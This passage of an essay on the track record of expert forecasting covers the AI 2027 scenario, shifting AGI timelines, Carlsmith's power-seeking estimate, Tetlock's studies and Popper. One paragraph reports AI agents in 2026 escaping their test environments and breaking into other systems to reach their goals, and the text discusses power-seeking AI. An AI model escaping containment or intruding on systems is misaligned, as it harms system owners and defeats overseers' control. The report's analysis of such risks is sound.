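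The scenario's writers think its descriptions held up better than its numbers. They had predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that companies would use them anyway. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead at two months or less. They had also predicted that no incident in 2025 would be as extreme as those of the two previous years, and they list as a possible counterexample the day xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler".

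One of their numbers shows how uncertain such grading is. The time horizon at which AI completes coding tasks with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of their central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Depending on which comparison they use, readers could call the forecast nearly perfect or say that it predicted a pace about one and a half times the real one.

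The part of the scenario that matters most for catastrophic risk cannot be graded yet. Many of the statements for 2025 concern computing power, revenue and test scores, and AI Futures Project concedes that the scenario's description of how companies train models to follow rules was already true when it was published. Accuracy on these items shows that the forecasters understand the industry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would turn against people.

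Worried forecasters have also changed their dates for AGI in response to events. During 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Other well-known forecasters did much the same, although their definitions of AGI vary. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025 Peter Wildeford, a leading forecaster, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, moved theirs later. Of those who published several dates, only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who revised a date made it earlier.

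Revising a forecast is a good sign, since a forecaster who never does so is ignoring new evidence. But when forecasters with different outlooks reverse direction together, twice in about two years, they are probably reacting to the same few product releases. If ten respected forecasters have shortened their timelines by the spring of 2026, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

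Company leaders' predicted dates are harder to grade because leaders tend to give them in interviews, without rules for deciding whether they came true. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was clearly not true of the software industry, but he has said it came true in many teams at Anthropic. Anyone planning a company's hiring around the prediction would have needed to know which group he meant.

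In 2026, AI agents escaped the environments where companies were testing them and broke into other computer systems. These incidents support safety researchers' long-standing prediction that capable AIs would get round restrictions in pursuit of a goal. But most practitioners expected something similar. In the 2023 survey, 82% of AI researchers thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, so they should be surprised mainly by how early it happened.

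The incidents are less direct evidence about the predictions that divide the groups. In the same survey, the median respondent gave less than even odds to only one of eleven possible traits of future AI, which was taking actions to gain power. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish its task has not shown that it seeks power for its own sake, although it might well gather resources for some other goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would lead them to raise their estimates, so they should now do so somewhat. How much depends on whether they doubted that AIs would misbehave or that misbehaving AIs could kill everyone, since the incidents are evidence only about whether AIs misbehave.

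### Dividing the question

A single probability of extinction combines several questions, and no group is expert in all of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith separated some of these in an estimate for 2070, which Hadshar sets out. He considered AI systems that can plan and act strategically at a high level:

- It will be possible and affordable to build them: 65%.
- If so, people will have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
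- If so, it will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- If so, some will seek power with serious results, such as more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 14%. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so he thought a little over a third of these disasters would become existential.

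Practitioners know most about what current systems can do and what the next ones will probably be able to do. Their advantage shrinks quickly as forecasts look further ahead. No group has earned much trust in predicting when advanced AI will arrive, and the groups' predictions now differ less than they did. According to Hadshar, superforecasters in 2022 expected an advanced AI, defined by four tests, in 2060, while nine AI experts expected it in 2046. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than its experts did.

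Safety researchers have the best claim to be heard on how training shapes the behavior of AI systems. Practitioners train the systems, but Field's results show that many have never studied how a trained system might come to pursue the wrong goal. This is also the subject on which the estimates matter most. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 10%, while keeping his other figures, lowers the estimated chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 14% to about 3%. Replacing it with 80% raises the estimate to 27%.

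Technical knowledge of AI helps little in predicting whether society would react in time, because that depends on governments, companies and voters. Superforecasters have a track record on politics, so their opinion is useful here. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The directive did not count as restricting a first release because the models were already on the market, but it suggests that governments may act sooner than a forecast limited to first releases would indicate.

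A planner could therefore take the estimate for each step from the group that knows most about it, instead of choosing one group's final number. But the steps depend on one another. For example, warning signs from early systems would make governments more likely to act, and someone who estimates the last step without knowing how the earlier ones turned out will miss this.

### Whether to defer to one group

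Practitioners can argue that they have built the systems, that they know how often frightening theories fail to match laboratory results, and that their typical estimate of 5% is not complacent. They also include thousands of people with no connection to any movement. But building a system and predicting its effects on the world are different skills, and the contradiction between their 5% and 10% medians suggests that many had no firm estimate to report. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Thinking about the risk may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

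Safety researchers are the only group who work on the question full time. Their choice of field is not in itself a reason to discount their views, just as people trust volcanologists about eruptions even though those with an interest in eruptions tend to become volcanologists. But volcanologists have seen many eruptions and can correct their theories. Safety researchers can now test some of their theories on real systems, but they cannot test the claim that a far more capable AI would defeat every attempt to stop it. Their estimates of whether that would happen rest on arguments that other specialists have heard and rejected.

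The case for trusting superforecasters is that they are accurate, practised at estimating small probabilities and relatively independent of the AI industry. They start from how often similar things have happened, which makes them less likely to be swayed by vivid stories. But this habit made them worse than the specialists at predicting AI test scores. Nor can they get a rate for human extinction from history, because anyone who looks back necessarily belongs to a species that has survived. Other forecasters with good records are far more worried than the superforecasters. Samotsvety, the group whose forecast Steinhardt bought, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, if no other catastrophe comes first.

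A planner who averages the groups' estimates still has to choose how much weight to give each, and the weight given to the most worried group largely determines the result. If the planner gives equal weight to 20% from the concerned specialists, 3% from the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters, the average is 7.8%, and the concerned specialists' estimate accounts for 86% of it. Giving the specialists only a tenth of the total weight and splitting the rest equally lowers the average to 3.5%, but their estimate still accounts for more than half of it.

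A paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when the main problem is ignorance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, and anyone who cares about stars should hear both numbers. A planner could likewise treat 0.38% and 20% as the ends of a range for AI risk and look for decisions that make sense at both.

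Some sceptics in the 2023 collaboration thought that most decisions would be the same whichever estimate was right. One wrote that a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 1% chance, because both are far too high. This is right for cheap precautions. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 3 million lives on the superforecasters' estimate, 24 million on the AI experts' and 160 million on the concerned specialists'. If the measure costs only money, it is probably worth taking on all three estimates. But if it also delayed new medicines enough to cause 10 million deaths, it would be a mistake on the superforecasters' estimate and well worth taking on the other two, so the planner would have to decide whom to believe.

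## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The experts in these cases were right about outcomes more often than about dates. Some of their dates were decades too early, and others were decades too late.

| Case | What the consensus said | Outcome | Timing error | Unstated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1930s | Most leading physicists saw no practical way to release it | Wrong | No date given; first reactor in 1942 | Nobody finds a reaction that sustains itself |
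| RAND panels, 1964 | Dates for twelve inventions | Eight of twelve right, read generously | Five too early, one by at least 40 years | Governments keep spending as in the early 1960s |
| Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | Dates usually 15–20 years ahead | About 70% right, at least in part | Not measured | No rival technology makes the idea unnecessary |
| Energy costs in 2019 | Costs too high for five of six technologies | All six already existed | Costs fell sooner than expected | Production grows no faster than expected |
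| Fusion power | Demonstration plant by 2000 | Open | At least 26 years too early | Congress pays for it |
| Quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 | 28–49% chance within ten years | Open | Unknown | Theorists find no unexpectedly large savings |
| 32 AI tasks, 2016 | About nine done by early 2023 | Ten done | Overall pace about right | None obvious |
| MATH test, 2021 | Score of 12.7% by June 2022 | Score of 50.3% | Too slow | No sudden breakthrough |
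| Famous mathematical problems | AI solves one by 2050 | Right | About 24 years too late | None obvious |
| Human-level AI | Even odds by 2047 | Open | Unknown | None obvious; the survey ruled out major disruption |
| Catastrophe from AI | Median chance of about 5% | Open | No date | Governments and companies respond as expected |

The open cases can't count for or against the experts' outcome forecasts. Fusion may still work, although the early dates predicted for it have passed. The blog post *Futurism’s Track Record* describes a similar pattern in older predictions, in which futurists judged feasibility fairly well but often expected technologies too soon. Its writer formed this impression from reading many predictions rather than counting how often they were right.

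The age of a forecast also affects which errors are visible. If a forecast made in 2023 had a median of 2050, the only error that could have shown up so far is that the date was too late, because it can't prove too early until 2050 has passed. The 1964 forecasts are old enough for both kinds of error to have shown up. Part of the contrast between fusion and mathematics may therefore come from the age of the forecasts, and some AI dates that look reasonable today may prove too early. This does not explain the low forecasts of AI test scores, many of which were for dates only a year or so ahead.

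### Practice and prompt feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They started from opposite experiences. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a house was likely to collapse. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and the training school's results showed that his confident judgments had almost no predictive value.

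They agreed that the environment must be regular, so that signs an expert can observe now reliably predict what happens later, and that the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive.

Technology forecasters rarely have both regular patterns to learn from and quick feedback on their forecasts. A fusion physicist gets quick feedback on experiments but can retire after forty years without seeing a fusion power station open. Forecasters of AI test scores come closest, because results arrive within a year and new tests keep appearing. Steinhardt's own forecasts in the second year of his project were much better than the ones he had paid for in the first, though one person's results in one year are weak evidence. Test scores are also not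 very regular, since a single system produced most of the jump on the MATH test.

Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job but not at others that look similar, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. This concept fits the cases better than a general verdict that experts are good or bad at forecasting. Rutherford was an expert on proton beams but not on untried methods, and Terence Tao knew about the Riemann hypothesis but not about how fast machines would improve.

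The two conditions apply to intuition, or judgments that come to mind without being worked out. Frisch and Peierls had no previous bombs to learn from, but they could calculate that one was practical. The survey dates for human-level AI are much closer to intuition, because few respondents had thought much about the date before. A planner should ask experts how they arrived at a date and give it less weight if they cannot explain.

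### Whether specialists beat informed outsiders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For each question, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, but did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did no better on their own subjects than on others, and did worse than simple rules that continued the recent past.

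Kahneman and Klein take this as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask how anyone could have known what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But Tetlock's main questions covered only one to five years, so they could not test longer forecasts. Kahneman and Klein also describe the experts as no better than "untrained readers of newspapers", but the undergraduates in the study did far worse than the experts, and the outsiders who matched the specialists were experts from other fields.

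In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored some longer forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 with horizons of up to 25 years. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to test a nuclear weapon and officially declare that they had one. Those asked in 1997 also estimated how likely various borders were to change.

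| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly better than the generalists on nuclear weapons, but the small difference on borders could easily be chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that the nuclear specialists' advantage grew with the forecast horizon. For a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that did not, the specialists' forecasts would rank the first as likelier about 97% of the time, compared with about 89% for the generalists' forecasts.

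Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and most participants answered the nuclear questions in about an hour. The specialists' lead also depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries whose nuclear status changed.

A likely reason for the lead is that a nuclear programme leaves signs years in advance. Tetlock and colleagues compare this kind of forecasting to the work of a structural engineer, who can't predict when a house will slide down a hill but can judge the risk from the slope, the soil and the foundations. A nuclear specialist can similarly look for reactors and uranium enrichment equipment.

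Tetlock's original finding only partly applies to technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. Specialist knowledge matters more when the question is whether something is feasible. Physicists could dismiss cold fusion because they knew how much radiation the reaction should have produced. An outsider with excellent general judgment but no knowledge of physics would have had to trust them.

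In Tetlock's study, the experts' style of thinking mattered more than their subject knowledge. He used "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea to everything and "foxes" for people who combine many smaller ideas. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If new evidence should have raised an estimate from 20% to 60%, a typical fox would have raised it to about 44% and a typical hedgehog to about 28%. Even good forecasters may therefore need several rounds of news to reach the right estimate.

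Hedgehogs gained more than foxes from averaging their forecasts. The hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than those of 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate. The hedgehogs' errors cancelled out because the hedgehogs had different big ideas. Averaging would not have helped the nuclear physicists of 1937 in this way, since nearly all of them made the same mistake.

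### Popper and the missing discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some forecasts are beyond anyone, however skilled. He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
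3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that a theoretical science of history is impossible and that historicism fails. He thought the second step of his argument, that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", was convincing in itself. For example, a physicist who predicted in 1933 exactly how a neutron would split uranium and release more neutrons would already have discovered fission on paper.

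However, people can predict that somebody will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. Landau foresaw a neutron chain reaction in 1934 but could not name a reaction that would work. AI researchers could likewise predict that a machine would solve a famous problem without knowing the solution.

Popper's argument therefore counts more against timing forecasts than against outcome forecasts. Someone who does not know what the missing step is can hardly tell how much work it will take.

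Suppose a new kind of power station would take ten years to build, but first somebody has to discover a material that can withstand the heat. If the chance of finding it is 5% each year, the chance that somebody has found it after *t* years is

1 − 0.95ᵗ

If the chance of finding the material is 5% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 10% after about two years, 50% after 13.5 and 90% after 45. Construction takes another ten years, so the median forecast for the power station is 23.5 years, with an 80% range from 12 to 55 years. If the material already existed, the forecast would be ten years plus any delays in construction. Nobody would actually know that the yearly chance was 5%, so the range should be wider.

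Trend extrapolation avoids some of this difficulty. Solar panels became cheaper through many small improvements, and someone using Wright's law did not have to know what the next one would be. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a trend, unlike a law of nature, can change when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, which is not true of human society.

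McDonough cites Thomas Malthus, who expected growing populations to run out of food. His prediction failed partly because people learned to produce more of it. New knowledge can also make progress much faster than the trend, as it did with the unsolved problems of mathematics.

Popper accepted predictions about society if they were conditional, meaning that they state what will happen if something else does. The 1976 fusion plan was conditional in this way, but Congress later set a target with a date and no condition.

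### Features of better forecasts

Five features tend to go with better forecasts, but each has at least one exception.

| Feature | Where it helped | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| A measured trend | Solar panel costs | Solutions to famous mathematical problems |
| A short horizon | RAND's forecasts with dates before 1975 | The MATH score ten months ahead |
| A precise question | Quantum survey answers that people can compare from year to year | The MATH score again |
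| No missing discovery | Global satellite communications | ITER, 18 years behind its first schedule |
| Stated conditions | The weapons panel's dates with and without a crash programme | Princeton's fusion reactor, which got its funding but missed its target |

A precise question mainly makes errors easier to find. None of the cases shows that precision makes forecasters more accurate, and the forecast for MATH was badly wrong even though everyone could agree on the score. If the question had been vague, however, the forecasters might have claimed afterwards that they had expected about 50%.

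The other features often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. The satellite forecast of 1964 had a four-year horizon and needed no new science, and governments were already paying for space programmes. ITER is more informative because it is very late despite having money and needing no fundamental discovery before it could start. Planners should therefore expect delays in large projects even when the science is settled.

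Stating conditions also helps when a forecast might change what people do. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's predictions of revolution and reform their businesses to prevent one. Warnings about AI could similarly lead governments to take precautions. If no catastrophe follows, people will disagree about whether the precautions worked or the danger was never real. Forecasters can reduce this problem by estimating the risk with and without the precautions.

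### Widening a forecast of 20 years

Suppose the median expert expects a safe implantable artificial kidney in 20 years, and a health service wants surgeons ready to implant it. Training the first surgeons would take eight years, and the programme would cost £4 million a year from the day it starts. Every year the device exists but the surgeons are not ready would cost £40 million in dialysis and lost health.

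If the health service treats the 20 years as certain, it will start the programme in year 12. To do better, it needs a range, which it can get by dividing the median by a factor for the lower date and multiplying it by the same factor for the upper date, with a 10% chance that the device arrives before the lower date and a 10% chance that it arrives after the upper one.

The cases suggest a factor of about three:

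- RAND's panel expected fusion power after 22 years. The world has now waited 62 years, or 2.8 times as long.
- ITER's partners expected to wait ten years for its first plasma. The current schedule implies 28 years, also 2.8 times as long.
- AI researchers expected a machine to need 27 years to solve a famous mathematical problem. It took three, so the forecast wait was nine times too long.

These are some of the worst errors, so a range that covered all of them would be too wide for an ordinary forecast. But the RAND respondents' factor of 1.8 was too small, since five of the twelve inventions had not arrived by the dates it implied. None of the twelve has yet taken more than three times the forecast wait, though fusion will pass that point in 2030. A factor of three is therefore a reasonable judgment, though not a measured constant. Since some forecasts were too early and others too late,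 the cases give no strong reason to change the median.

With a factor of three, there is a 10% chance that the kidney arrives within 6.7 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 60.

The health service can now work out when to start. Delaying the programme by a year saves £4 million. It also adds an expected cost of £40 million multiplied by *p*, the chance that the device will already exist when the surgeons would have been ready. Waiting is worthwhile only while

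40*p* < 4

or while *p* is below 10%. The surgeons should therefore be ready by the date at which the device has a 10% chance of existing.

| How the service treats the forecast | Surgeons should be ready | Programme should start |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 years | Year 20 | Year 12 |
| Factor of 1.8 | Year 11.1 | Year 3.1 |
| Factor of 3 | Year 6.7 | Now, already 1.3 years late |

The median is 20 years in every row, but the start date varies by twelve years. Doubt about whether the device will ever arrive makes little difference. If the service gives a 10% chance that it never will, and the logarithm of the wait otherwise follows a bell curve, the date by which it has a 10% chance of arriving moves only from 6.7 years to 7.0.

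The late end of the range matters too, because if the kidney takes 60 years, the programme will have cost £240 million before anyone can use it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observable events will make them reconsider. For example, the health service could expand the programme if a patient lives for a year with a prototype, and suspend it if the main trials fail.

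It could also look for a way to shorten the preparation. Suppose it can spend £3 million now on designing the course and training the teachers, and this cuts the remaining preparation from eight years to four. It could then wait 2.7 years before starting the £4 million programme and still have surgeons ready by year 6.7. Compared with starting the full programme today, spending the £3 million would save £10.8 million in running costs, and the surgeons would be ready 1.3 years sooner.
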